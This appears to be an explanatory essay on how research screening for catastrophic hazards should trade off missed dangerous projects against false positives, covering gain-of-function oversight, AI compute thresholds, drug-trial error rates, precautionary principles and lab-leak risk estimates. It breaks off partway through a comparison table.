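# Asymmetric error costs in screening research for catastrophic hazards

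## What are the two errors, and why is one said to be cheap?

Some research could kill very large numbers of people if it went wrong or someone misused the results. Governments, funders and laboratories therefore sort research projects, ideally before the work begins, to find the few that need special care. Much of this attention goes to experiments on pathogens (the viruses, bacteria and other agents that cause disease) and to the training of the most capable artificial intelligence models. Any sorting rule can let a dangerous project through or hold up a harmless one. A common argument holds that the first error is so much worse than the second that the rule should err toward flagging too many projects.

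### From trigger to decision

Harris, in *Dual-Use Threats*, describes Denmark's simple version of the process. A scientist planning an experiment fills in a questionnaire from the national biosecurity agency. If the work could have any of eleven listed outcomes, the scientist must contact the agency, whose staff decide how to handle the risk. They may require a licence, or limit who takes part and what the scientist publishes.

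Most systems have the same parts. Here, the eleven outcomes are the trigger, the criterion that makes a project stand out. The questionnaire is the screen, the first sorting step, and a "yes" on it is a flag. The agency's staff then examine each flagged project case by case. This review ends in approval, changed conditions or refusal.

A screen can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways:

| | The project poses a catastrophic hazard | The project poses no catastrophic hazard |
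|---|---|---|
| **The screen flags it** | True positive: reviewers look at a project that needs it | False positive: reviewers look at a harmless project |
| **The screen does not flag it** | False negative, or miss: a hazardous project goes ahead unexamined | True negative: a harmless project goes ahead |

"Harmless" here means only that the project could not cause a catastrophe. It may still carry the ordinary risks of laboratory work.

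Suppose a funder screens 10,000 projects, of which ten are hazardous. The base rate, the share of all screened projects that are hazardous, is then 0.1%. If the screen flags nine of the ten, its sensitivity (the share of hazardous projects that it flags) is 90%, and there is one miss. Suppose it also flags 5% of the 9,990 harmless projects, which is about 500. That 5% is its false positive rate. The reviewers then have roughly 509 projects to examine, nine of which are hazardous. When hazardous projects are this rare, even a good screen flags mostly harmless ones.

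To catch the tenth hazardous project, the funder might have to lower its threshold so far that it flags 1,000 harmless projects instead of 500. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false positive.

### The two fields

In biology the argument centres on gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or enhanced property. Only a small part of this research makes pathogens more dangerous, but many writers use the term only for that part. The best-known case is a pair of studies from 2012. Selgelid (2016) recounts in *Gain-of-Function Research* how two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the best animal model for human influenza. They wanted to learn whether the virus could evolve in nature to pass from person to person. Critics replied that the altered virus might escape, or that the papers might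 help someone build a weapon.

By then the US government had a name for the wider category, dual-use research of concern (DURC), which meant legitimate life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. According to *Improved understanding of biorisk for research involving microbial modification*, a project needed review if it used one of fifteen listed pathogens and toxins and if researchers could reasonably anticipate one of seven experimental outcomes. A separate 2017 framework, P3CO, covered work that enhances potential pandemic pathogens. The rules have changed several times since. In 2025 the government began using the term dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research for work that makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven listed ways and could have significant societal consequences. Its latest policy dates from July 2026.

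Lists are easy to apply, but they miss any pathogen that nobody has put on them. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in the New York Times that when US advisers proposed broader rules in 2023, much of the debate was about whether oversight should cover only specific pathogens and experiments or any research that could plausibly cause a dangerous outbreak. Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert who favoured the broader version, told them, "The outcome is what matters."

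In artificial intelligence, screening usually applies to a training run, the long computation that produces a model. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Nobody knows exactly what such a model will be able to do before it is trained, but developers can estimate how much arithmetic the run will take, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is a trigger set at some amount of that arithmetic. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that the EU's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk and puts stricter requirements on their providers. Other proposals and laws use 10²⁶.

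Compute is at best a proxy for danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats any useful threshold as a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) conclude that compute should serve only as an initial filter. They add that cruder proxies should trigger less costly and less final requirements, a principle that applies equally to pathogen lists.

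### What happens after a flag

So how much does a false positive cost? It depends almost entirely on what the flag sets in motion, and the range is enormous.

The simplest reviews take only a form and a short conversation. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) looked back at projects in its own laboratories and concluded that dual-use review fitted easily into existing safety reviews, with "no additional cost" and no adverse effect on research progress, as Harris reports. NIH was assessing its own procedure, so this conclusion deserves some caution. The 2014 US policy for research institutions was more demanding. It required a risk-benefit assessment and, for any project that met the DURC definition, a plan to reduce the risk, which a federal agency had to approve and the institution had to review every year. A scientist whose project needs such a plan may wait for months or redesign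 the experiment.

The most burdensome false positives stop research. In October 2014 the White House paused funding for new gain-of-function studies on influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked scientists already doing such work to pause voluntarily. Projects were halted first and examined afterwards. The White House later lifted the pause for five MERS studies and two influenza studies. Anyone who thinks those seven should never have stopped would count the lost time as harm from a false positive, and an estimate based on paperwork would not include it.

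The same spread exists in AI. A compute threshold might require a developer to register a model with the government, or it might determine who may train at all. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for example, proposes a regime in which only developers who submit to oversight would be authorised to train potentially risky frontier systems. The threshold could be 10²⁶ FLOP in both cases, but the consequences of wrongly crossing it would differ by orders of magnitude.

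A flag only marks a project for attention, a review takes time and may change the project, and a prohibition ends it. People who favor broad screening are nearly always arguing for flags, while its critics are often objecting to long reviews and prohibitions, so the two sides can agree on every fact and still misunderstand each other.

### Why nobody can simply count the errors

The record does not classify projects as hazardous or harmless, so it cannot be used to count how many hazardous projects reviewers let through or how many harmless ones they held up.

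Misses rarely come to light, because a hazardous project is one that might cause a catastrophe, and most such projects never will. Any sensible reviewer would want to see an experiment with a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a pandemic, yet 999 times out of 1,000 it would end quietly and look exactly like a harmless one. If a screen missed ten such experiments, there would still be about a 99% chance that none of them started a pandemic. The co-chairs of the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* wrote in 2017 that there had been no public reports of serious biosecurity incidents in the United States since 2001. That is good news, but it could mean either that there were hardly any hazardous projects or that there were a fair number and some luck.

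False positives are also hard to identify. A flag can be correct even when reviewers later clear the project, because they may have asked for a safer strain or a better laboratory first. In that case, the project was hazardous as proposed, and the changes made it harmless. Even if the reviewers changed nothing, the flag doesn't show that the screen was badly designed, since a first sorting step is supposed to pass on some doubtful cases. Such a flag is still strictly a false positive, and reviewing it takes time.

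Little can be inferred from the counts that exist. Harris reports that initial screening of two sets of NIH projects flagged 101 of 3,444 and 12 of 734, and that expert review found only two projects that met the DURC definition. Journals flagged a much smaller share. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, cites 74,000 biological submissions to the Nature Publishing Group, of which editors identified 28 as having dual-use potential and rejected none for that reason. It appeared to him that since 2003 no formal civilian review had ultimately judged the risks of a piece of research to outweigh its benefits.

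Rappert gives reasons to doubt that reviews found so little only because there was almost nothing to find. Many schemes relied on scientists to identify concerns in their own work, and surveys suggested that few scientists knew much about such concerns. Reviewers generally took the benefits of research for granted and asked for proof of the risks. They also had little information about who might misuse a result, or how. In a 2007 survey, nearly one in six of the American life scientists who answered had changed their research in some way because of worries about bioterrorism. This weakly suggests that formal review missed some concerns, since only 16% of those approached completed the survey.

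A narrower rule led officials to refuse a much larger share of proposals than the broad ones, which almost never led to refusal. According to Harris, scientists proposed 91 "restricted experiments", a small class of genetic work that needs special permission, to the US health department between 2006 and 2013. The department approved 31. The other 60, about two in three, all involved putting drug-resistance traits into dangerous listed agents, and officials refused them because they judged the potential risk to public health too serious. Neither refusal rate measures how many hazardous projects fell outside the rules.

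Every screen is also limited because scientists do not always know what an experiment will produce. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives this as one reason it expects gain-of-function research to be hard to regulate. The standard example is from 2001, when Australian researchers looking for a contraceptive to control mice unexpectedly made a lethal mousepox virus. A screen based on expected outcomes might well have passed the experiment.

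### The argument for a wide net

With the error rates so uncertain, the case for a wide net leans on the size of the stakes. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. A miss can be catastrophic, and nobody can undo it.
2. A false positive costs little, and reviewers can correct it by clearing the project.
3. Policymakers can widen the screen without other effects: reviewers stay as careful as before, the rule keeps its political support, and the research stays where it is.
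4. Therefore policymakers should widen the screen.

The bluntest version comes from AI policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) considers a rule that makes developers register a system with the government once its cost or compute passes a threshold. This would let the government see what is being built. The downside is that some companies would accidentally have to do more paperwork than regulators intended, which the paper calls "practically negligible" compared with the societal risks of AI.

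Casper and colleagues do not make this claim about every rule. They separate process regulation, which governs how developers work (registration, documentation, risk assessments), from substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems. For substantive rules they want careful cost-benefit analysis, and they accept that compute can be a poor proxy for risk. Premise 2 is plausible as they use it because they apply it only to flags that impose little burden. One worry is that a registration requirement could later become a permit requirement. They answer that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded policymakers to adopt them. That seems fair as a point about democratic choice, but it leaves open how much burden a flag might eventually impose.

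In *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens*, Pannu, Palmer and colleagues (2022) make a more guarded case about pathogens. They want the DURC rules to cover all human pathogens, and animal and plant pathogens too, instead of the fifteen listed agents. They support premise 1 by arguing that a pathogen can be catastrophic without being especially lethal or extremely contagious. COVID-19 killed fewer than 1% of the people it infected and still caused deaths and economic shock across the world, and in each of the past four influenza pandemics an infected person passed the virus on to fewer than two others on average. On premise 2, they stress that a wider scope "does not necessarily mean preventing this work from occurring", only that it must pass an independent assessment. But they concede that rigorous reviews have costs and that a larger programme would need more resources, and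 they never call the cost negligible.

The Institute for Progress' *Mitigating Risks from Dual-Use Research* (2023) shows where even supporters of broader oversight think premise 2 fails. It recommends expanding oversight, ending blanket exclusions, and using questionnaires to help researchers judge their own proposals. But it also proposes an exemption for work on vaccines and treatments against a pathogen already circulating in a declared emergency. In a pandemic, delaying such work by a few weeks for review can lead to deaths, and approving it afterwards does not recover the lost time.

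No one quoted here wants to flag all research, though the premises, taken literally, would require it: misses are terrible, false positives do almost no harm, and almost any research could serve some harmful purpose. The Center for Health Security (2023) at Johns Hopkins University, commenting on the proposed US rules, pointed out that they would cover a much smaller subset of research than the rules on human subjects do. So supporters of broad screening also treat false positives as a real harm at some point, and the disagreement is about how large that harm is and how broad the screening should be.

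### Where the objections land

Four objections recur in both fields, and none of them needs to deny premise 1.

The loss of beneficial research counts against premise 2. *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined*, a response to the advisers' 2023 proposals, warns that unnecessary review would slow most microbiology in the United States, raise its costs and discourage young scientists. It adds that microbial diseases take a massive toll every year while research to reduce it is delayed. If this is right, a false positive can also lead to deaths, and some of its damage is as permanent as that of a miss. The strength of this objection depends largely on whether the review would in fact be unnecessary, and on whether most of the field would face a full review or only a form.

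The other three objections dispute premise 3, and they would have force even if false positives did no harm to the scientists concerned. One is that reviewers who must read 500 harmless proposals may read the nine hazardous ones less well. In *When All Research Is Dual Use*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Sam Weiss Evans observes that oversight already devotes so much to research that officials know might be concerning that barely anything is left for the rest. He draws a different conclusion, that lists of known threats direct attention to the wrong places, but both arguments assume that attention is scarce.

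Another objection is political. Screening rules that scientists and companies regard as excessive may lose the support they need and be repealed, which would end the screening. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, accept that censoring some dual-use research seems justifiable, but warn that regulators may use overly simple cost-benefit reasoning about catastrophe to rationalise excessive regulation. The political objection goes further than this warning by predicting that bad rules will cause good ones to be repealed too.

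The last is leakage, the share of restricted research that continues in another jurisdiction or under another funder. Privately funded work already lies outside much US oversight. Undark's *Overseeing the Research That Might Start a Pandemic* (2024) quotes Gerald Epstein, a former White House biosecurity official, who wrote that the risks of such work "do not disappear merely because no government funds are involved". Epstein was arguing for extending the rules, but his point also explains why leakage matters, since a pandemic that began in a laboratory outside the screen's reach would still spread to the country that had tightened the screen.

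## How does the ratio of costs decide how wide the net should be?

Even if a miss is far worse than a false positive, a wide net can be a mistake, because avoiding one miss may take hundreds or thousands of false positives. To choose a width, a funder needs to know how much harm each error does and how likely a project is to be hazardous. If premise 3 holds, so that a wider screen doesn't make reviewers less careful, lose political support or drive research abroad, the funder can choose the width from these quantities with simple arithmetic.

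### The break-even probability

For a single project, let p be the probability that it is hazardous, given what the scientist has told the funder so far. Let F be the cost of a false positive, which includes the reviewers' time, the scientist's time and the value lost when results come late or never. Let M be the expected harm that a review would avert if the project is hazardous.

If the funder flags the project, there is a probability of 1 − p that it was harmless, and then the flag has cost F for nothing. If the funder lets it pass, there is a probability of p that it was hazardous, and then nobody averts M. On average, flagging does more good than harm when

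p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

The fraction on the right is the cut-off. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%, and the funder should flag only those projects that are more likely to be hazardous than not. If M is 99 times F, the cut-off falls to 1%, and if M is a million times F, it falls to about one in a million. So people who say that asymmetric costs call for a wide net are right about the direction. (Strictly speaking, reviewing a hazardous project takes time too, so M is what remains after subtracting that cost. The difference is tiny when M is large.)

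M is the chance that the hazardous project would cause a catastrophe if nobody reviewed it, times the size of the catastrophe, times the share of the risk that review removes. Treating M as the full cost of a pandemic, which might be trillions of dollars, overstates it. The chance is usually small, since most hazardous projects end without a catastrophe. If reviewers approve a hazardous project without changing anything, the share is zero, and so is M, however deadly the pathogen. This also complicates the case for very light flags. Registering a project costs little, but it removes no risk if nobody acts on the registration, so a policymaker who makes flags lighter may lower M along with F.

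### Ten thousand proposals

The following numbers are only illustrative. In the earlier example, a wide screen of 10,000 proposals flagged nine of the ten hazardous ones and about 500 harmless ones. A narrow screen, with a sensitivity of 70% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, would flag seven hazardous proposals and about 50 harmless ones. The wide screen therefore catches two more hazardous proposals but produces about 450 more false positives. It is the better choice if 2M is more than 450F, which means M must be more than 225 times F.

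Suppose that a hazardous project has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss and that review would remove half of that risk. M is then $50 million, which is a lot of money but only 1/200,000 of the loss from the catastrophe.

If each flag costs $20,000, perhaps a few weeks of people's time, the 450 extra false positives cost $9 million, and catching the two extra hazards is worth $100 million, so the wide screen is well worth its cost. If each flag costs $1 million because laboratories stand idle while they wait, the same false positives cost $450 million, and the funder should keep the narrow screen, even though the catastrophe would be just as bad.

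The same sum works for every step from no screening at all to flagging everything:

| Step | Extra hazardous projects flagged | Extra harmless projects flagged | Worthwhile if M is more than | With M at $50 million, worthwhile if a flag costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From no screen to the narrow screen | 7 | about 50 | about 7F | about $7 million |
| From the narrow screen to the wide one | 2 | about 450 | about 225F | about $220,000 |
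| From the wide screen to flagging everything | 1 | about 9,490 | about 9,490F | about $5,300 |

Each additional hazard takes more false positives to find than the one before, so the funder has to judge each widening of the screen separately. Suppose each flag costs $500,000. The wide screen averts $450 million of expected harm for $250 million, but the narrow screen averts $350 million for only $25 million. Widening the screen therefore averts another $100 million for another $225 million, which is not worth the cost even though the wide screen is better than no screening.

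The last row shows that, in this example, a flag would have to cost less than about $5,300 for the asymmetry argument, taken literally, to require flagging all research. A short form might well be that cheap, but a form alone is unlikely to remove half the risk.

These results depend heavily on the 1-in-100,000 chance. If the chance is one in a million, M drops to $5 million and the wide screen barely pays for itself even at $20,000 a flag. If it is one in 10,000, the wide screen pays for itself at $1 million a flag. The base rate matters just as much. If 100 of the 10,000 projects were hazardous instead of ten, the wide screen would be worthwhile once M exceeded about 22 times F.

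Real estimates are uncertain by much more than a factor of ten. In *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018), Imperiale and Casadevall, two microbiologists who served on the US biosecurity advisory board, write that there is no consensus on the risks and benefits because risk assessments rest on assumptions that lead to widely divergent estimates, and because nobody can measure the value of research in real time. They suggest that the importance of the scientific question should determine how much risk is acceptable. They argue that a gain-of-function experiment might be justified under safe conditions if it would show whether a virus in the wild could spread among mammals, but not if it would give HIV a new way to spread.

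Their proposal implies that F differs from project to project. A false positive does a lot of harm when it delays an experiment that answers an urgent question, and almost none when it delays a pointless one, so a single cut-off for all research will be too low for some of it and too high for the rest. But the urgent questions are often about the most dangerous pathogens, where M is large as well.

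### What drug regulators can calculate

Drug regulators face a similar choice with far better data. They can approve a drug that doesn't work (a Type I error, which corresponds to a miss in screening) or reject one that does (a Type II error, which corresponds to a false positive). By convention, a trial should give an ineffective drug no more than a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what that limit would be if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) chose it to minimise expected harm. They got 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

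Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explain the method in an earlier working paper with the same title. They measure both errors on one scale of lost health, from 0 for none to 1 for death. A patient who takes a useless drug suffers its side effects, which they rate at 0.07 for every disease. For a patient who goes without an effective drug, the harm is the severity of the disease. They estimate this by adding up the deaths and the years lived with disability, weighted by how disabling the condition is, and dividing by the number of people who have the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, about ten times the score for side effects, and prostate cancer scores 0.05, slightly less than side effects.

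They also count the harm done during the trial. If the drug is useless, everyone in the treatment group takes it without benefit. If it works, every additional participant delays its arrival for all other patients. They then choose the number of participants and the pass mark that together minimize expected harm. For the deadliest diseases, the best trial is smaller as well as more lenient, with 1,027 patients in each group for pancreatic cancer against 2,414 for prostate cancer. Research oversight may likewise have to be faster and accept more misses when delay is deadly.

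Their pass mark depends on the ratio of the two costs multiplied by the odds that the drug works, just as the decision to flag a project depends on M/F and the odds that the project is hazardous. They assume that half of all candidate drugs work. If they raise that to 60% for pancreatic cancer, the best error rate rises from 27.9% to 51.2%. The change from 50% to 60% is small compared with the uncertainty about how many research projects are hazardous.

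Montazerhodjat and Lo also run the calculation backwards, supposing that the 2.5% convention is optimal and working out which disease would make it so. For a typical trial, with a 90% chance of detecting an effective drug, that disease would have a severity of 0.02 and about 17,500 patients. None of the 25 leading causes of death they studied is that mild. The same calculation can be done for research screens. A funder who picks the wide screen in the example is acting as if M were at least 225 times F, and one who refuses to flag everything is acting as if M were less than about 9,490 times F. Advocates on both sides could state their ratios, which would at least show whether they disagree about the hazards or about the cost of a flag.

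The method applies to research screening better than the numbers do. Regulators have death records for each disease and trials with thousands of patients, and both kinds of error they can make harm health. Research screening has no comparable record, and the model's 0.07 for side effects does not account for a rare disaster. Even in medicine, fixed error rates remain a natural starting point. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a comment on the agency's guidance, notes that the first approach the agency proposes for designing a trial is calibration to the Type I error rate.

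### Blame and invisible losses

So far F and M have been costs to society, but the official who sets the screen may face quite different ones. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from a free-market organisation, argues that the FDA is too cautious because its two errors bring different publicity. At least some victims of a bad drug can be identified, and newspapers write about them, but patients who die because the agency rejected a good drug go unnoticed, in an "invisible graveyard." The Mercatus Center, a policy institute that generally favours lighter regulation, also attributes the agency's caution to fear of being blamed for products it approved.

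Both cite Montazerhodjat and Lo in support, but the calculation fits their case only for severe diseases. For diabetes and prostate cancer, it suggests the convention is too lenient. Montazerhodjat and Lo themselves call it "uninformed and vacuous" to criticise regulators as too conservative or too aggressive without specifying the burden of disease. The point about incentives is still plausible. If nobody blames an official for lost benefits, the official's F is smaller than society's and the cut-off will be too low.

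The same bias may exist in research oversight. An official who cleared an experiment that started a pandemic would certainly be blamed, while nobody would be blamed if a review delayed a vaccine by two years. But officials also face pressure in the other direction, because a scientist whose project is waiting knows who is holding it up and can complain, while most misses are never discovered. An official who expects to be in the job for five years may also care little about a 1-in-100,000 risk. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) argues that politicians may likewise delay precautions unjustifiably when the costs are immediate and the benefits are in the distant future.

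The bias probably changes with the news. Complaints come from scientists in quiet years and from everybody else after an accident. Selgelid notes that the US pause on gain-of-function funding in 2014 followed reports of mishaps with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in government laboratories. Those reports may have given officials good reason to raise their estimate of the risk, but they also made a future miss much more embarrassing, and the two effects are hard to tell apart.

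### When nobody knows the probabilities

The formula needs a value for p and a chance of catastrophe, and sometimes there is no sound basis for either. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, discusses situations in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. He gives artificial intelligence as an example, and doubts that anyone has grounds for saying whether the chance that it will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

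Often, though, officials know a range and may not need the exact figure. Sunstein recommends break-even analysis. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth having anywhere in that range. In the worked example, if each flag costs $20,000, the wide screen is worth its cost when a hazardous project has more than about a one-in-1.1-million chance of causing the catastrophe. If each flag costs $1 million, the chance has to be above one in 22,000. An official who is confident that the true chance is between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 can widen the screen in either case. If the plausible range runs from one in 1,000 to one in ten million, break-even analysis doesn't settle whether to widen it.

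Some people would then turn to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Selgelid uses an invented case about H5N1 research to show how far maximin can depart from expected value. Without the research, there is a 10% chance that the virus evolves naturally into a pandemic strain and kills 100 million people, so the expected toll is 10 million deaths. The research may lead to better control measures that reduce the toll of a natural pandemic, but it adds a small risk of an accident or attack, including a 0.06% chance of 2.5 billion deaths. The expected toll with the research is 9.66 million deaths. The research should therefore go ahead if the aim is to minimize expected deaths, but not under maximin, because its worst outcome is 2.5 billion deaths rather than 100 million.

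Many people will feel that maximin gets this case right. Selgelid compares it with a bet on a single roll of a die, in which a six costs $100,000 and any other number wins $20,001. On average the bet gains 83 cents, but almost nobody without millions to spare would take it. However, maximin doesn't take into account how likely each outcome is, how much the worst cases differ, or what people give up to avoid the worst one. Someone who followed it strictly would refuse research with enormous benefits if its worst case were even slightly worse than that of doing nothing.

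The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin only when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care little about what they would lose by avoiding it. He takes these conditions from John Rawls and adds that the threat must be realistic. Sunstein replies that the condition about losses makes the rule nearly trivial, since people should of course pay $1 to remove an unknown risk of catastrophe, and that real precautions usually cost much more. He still thinks that officials can often ask, even without probabilities, how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes and how much they would lose by ruling it out.

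A light flag is easier to justify than a heavy one. A developer who registers a large training run loses very little, so a regulator can justify registration without knowing how likely a disaster is. A ban on the same run might deprive society of a valuable model, so the regulator would need to know much more to justify it. Sunstein (2006) argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about it, they should act early to secure an "option" to prevent it later. A flag can be such an option. It imposes some burden now, but it gives officials the chance to step in before an experiment begins or a model is released. It is worthwhile only if they would be able and willing to do so.

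### Catastrophes that research might prevent

Precautionary principles turn this sort of reasoning into a general rule, but they vary a great deal. The mild version in the Rio Declaration of 1992 holds only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, finds this version quite sensible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts it with the Wingspread statement of 1998, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out an activity. Under Sunstein's own catastrophic-harm principle, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophic outcomes are possible.

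The philosopher Neil Manson divides such principles into three parts: the feared damage, the amount of evidence needed to act, and the proposed remedy. He objects to principles that treat the bare possibility of a catastrophe as enough evidence. His objection resembles a familiar reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, and his critics answered that a different god might reward disbelief. Similarly, for any catastrophe an activity might cause, someone can imagine one the remedy might cause. If a possible escape from the laboratory is enough reason to stop an influenza experiment, then the possibility that the experiment would have led to a vaccine against the next pandemic is enough reason to continue it.

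Sunstein makes the same criticism of strong precautionary principles, using genetically modified crops as an example. The crops might do serious harm, but there might be famines without them. One remedy is to set a higher standard of evidence. In Selgelid's account, Sunstein's principle applies only if the catastrophe is sufficiently likely, although it is unclear how likely it must be. The philosopher Steve Clarke points out that this does not always help, since the risks of doing the research and of refusing it may both pass the threshold.

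The objection refutes a rule that looks at only one side, but it is much weaker against the cut-off formula, because F can include the lost chance of preventing a catastrophe. Suppose each false positive carries a one-in-a-billion chance that the world fails to prevent a $10 trillion loss. That adds $10,000 to F, raising it from $20,000 to $30,000, and the wide screen is still clearly worthwhile. If the chance is one in ten million, it adds $1 million, and the wide screen is no longer worthwhile.

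Whether a flag delays a project or stops it matters a great deal here. A vaccine study that waits two weeks for clearance will usually produce the same vaccine, so a threshold of one in ten million might be far too high. For a study that loses its funding and never restarts, it might be too low. Nobody has good data on either outcome. Some doubts apply to both risks and benefits. Critics of the H5N1 experiments said that results in ferrets might not carry over to humans, which would make the research less useful. Selgelid recounts that Imperiale and Casadevall replied that this would also make the altered viruses less of a threat to humans.

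### Very small chances of very large losses

Another worry is that the catastrophic loss can outweigh everything else in the calculation. As M grows without limit, the cut-off falls towards zero, and eventually the funder has to flag any project with the slightest chance of being hazardous. Suppose someone values the loss in the worked example at a million times $10 trillion, because the catastrophe would also prevent all future generations from existing. M then rises to $50 trillion, and the funder should flag all 10,000 proposals even at $1 million each. The same would be true if the chance of catastrophe were a thousand times lower, at one in 100 million.

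Economists have had this argument about climate change. In 2009 Martin Weitzman showed that if the probabilities of ever larger losses shrink too slowly, the expected loss may have no upper limit, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down. *Decision theory and the doom scenario of climate catastrophe* (2016), a hostile blog post, calls this a mathematical version of Pascal's wager and quotes Weitzman's term for what follows, a "generalized precautionary principle". The comparison is fair in one respect, because in both arguments an enormous stake makes up for almost any lack of evidence.

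A precautionary principle that gives catastrophes special weight is difficult to combine with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and more ordinary goods. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) illustrates this by proving impossibility results for two plausible formulations of the principle. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) examines a related argument by Martin Peterson that the principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice and so cannot serve as a decision rule. Most people would not close every virology laboratory to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk. Because they accept some trade-offs, precaution can only be one consideration among several for them.

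A common reply is to ignore risks below some level of probability or credibility, as Gardiner and Sunstein both do in different ways. This excludes disasters that are merely imagined, but it can fail badly if officials apply it to one project at a time. Ten thousand experiments, each with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, together carry a risk of about 1%, which an official who dismissed them one by one would miss. The threshold should therefore apply to the combined risk of all the research a rule covers.

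The better reply, at least for screening, is to count enormous stakes on both sides. Anyone who includes future generations in M must also include them in F, because a flag might delay research that would have protected them. Suppose the catastrophes that research might cause and prevent are equally large, and so large that ordinary costs hardly matter. In the worked example, review of a hazardous project reduces the chance of catastrophe by one in 200,000. If a false positive increases it by one in ten million, M is 50 times F, whether the catastrophe costs $10 trillion or a million times more. That ratio justifies the narrow screen, which needs 7, but not the wide one, which needs 225. The case for a wider net would then be strengthened by evidence that reviewers remove more of the risk or that harmless projects lose little in review, but not by a larger catastrophe.

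## How much harm could a missed pathogen experiment do?

The worked example assumed that a hazardous project has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and almost every result depended on that guess. Scientists have tried to calculate this chance from laboratory records for experiments that make influenza more transmissible, but two of their estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million.

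### The bird flu experiments

The dispute grew out of the two H5N1 studies that made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In nature, the virus had killed more than half of the few people with confirmed infections, but it did not pass from person to person. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. Both worked under a grant from the US National Institutes of Health, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. Selgelid quotes Fouchier calling his strain "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", which his critics later held against him.

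Fouchier's work had passed an institutional biosafety review. But the US government, which was helping to fund it, had no general policy on research that creates or enhances pathogens able to cause a pandemic (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on research that could be misused, did not consider the experiments until late 2011, after the teams had submitted their papers to Science and Nature. By then the viruses existed, and the board could advise only on what the journals should publish.

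It first recommended that the journals leave out details that might help someone misuse the research. But in March 2012, after reading revised versions, its members voted unanimously for publishing one paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing the other.

No trigger existed in this case, so none failed. Shortly after the vote, the government issued its first DURC policy, which would have covered the research because it listed H5N1 among its agents and greater transmissibility among its outcomes. Epstein objects that the policy held work that might start a pandemic to no higher standard than work that risked much less.

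### Two estimates

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby estimated the expected deaths from such experiments in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection spreads out of control and by the number of deaths in the resulting pandemic.

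The first number comes from US records of laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. These laboratories had four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or roughly 0.2% per laboratory per year. A second set of records, from a federal institute's own laboratories, showed three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year.

The second number, the chance that one such infection would spread widely, was 10% to 20% in an earlier simulation and ranged from 5% to 60% in simpler models. Lipsitch and Inglesby combined the wider range with the first set of records and estimated a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. That is one expected pandemic for every 1,000 to 10,000 years that a laboratory spends on this work.

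One paper assumes that a new strain would infect 24% to 38% of the world's population, as past influenza pandemics did. Because nobody knows how deadly the strain would be, the paper uses fatality rates from 1% to 60%, the higher figure being roughly the rate among known human cases of H5N1. In a world of seven billion people, those inputs give between 17 million and 1.6 billion deaths. (The paper gives the lower figure as 2 million, apparently by mistake, since its expected death tolls fit a number near 20 million.) Averaged over all years, including those in which nothing happens, the estimated toll is 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

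Fouchier replied the following month. Historical averages, Fouchier (2015) argued in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, say little about a facility built for this particular research. His staff handle the virus only inside airtight cabinets under negative pressure, and they work in pairs when animals are involved. They are all vaccinated against the strain, take antiviral drugs after any possible exposure and go into quarantine. He gave each precaution a number and multiplied them together. The table sets his adjustments against the earlier estimate, for one laboratory with ten workers:

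| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Factor by which Fouchier's estimate is lower |
|---|---|---|---|
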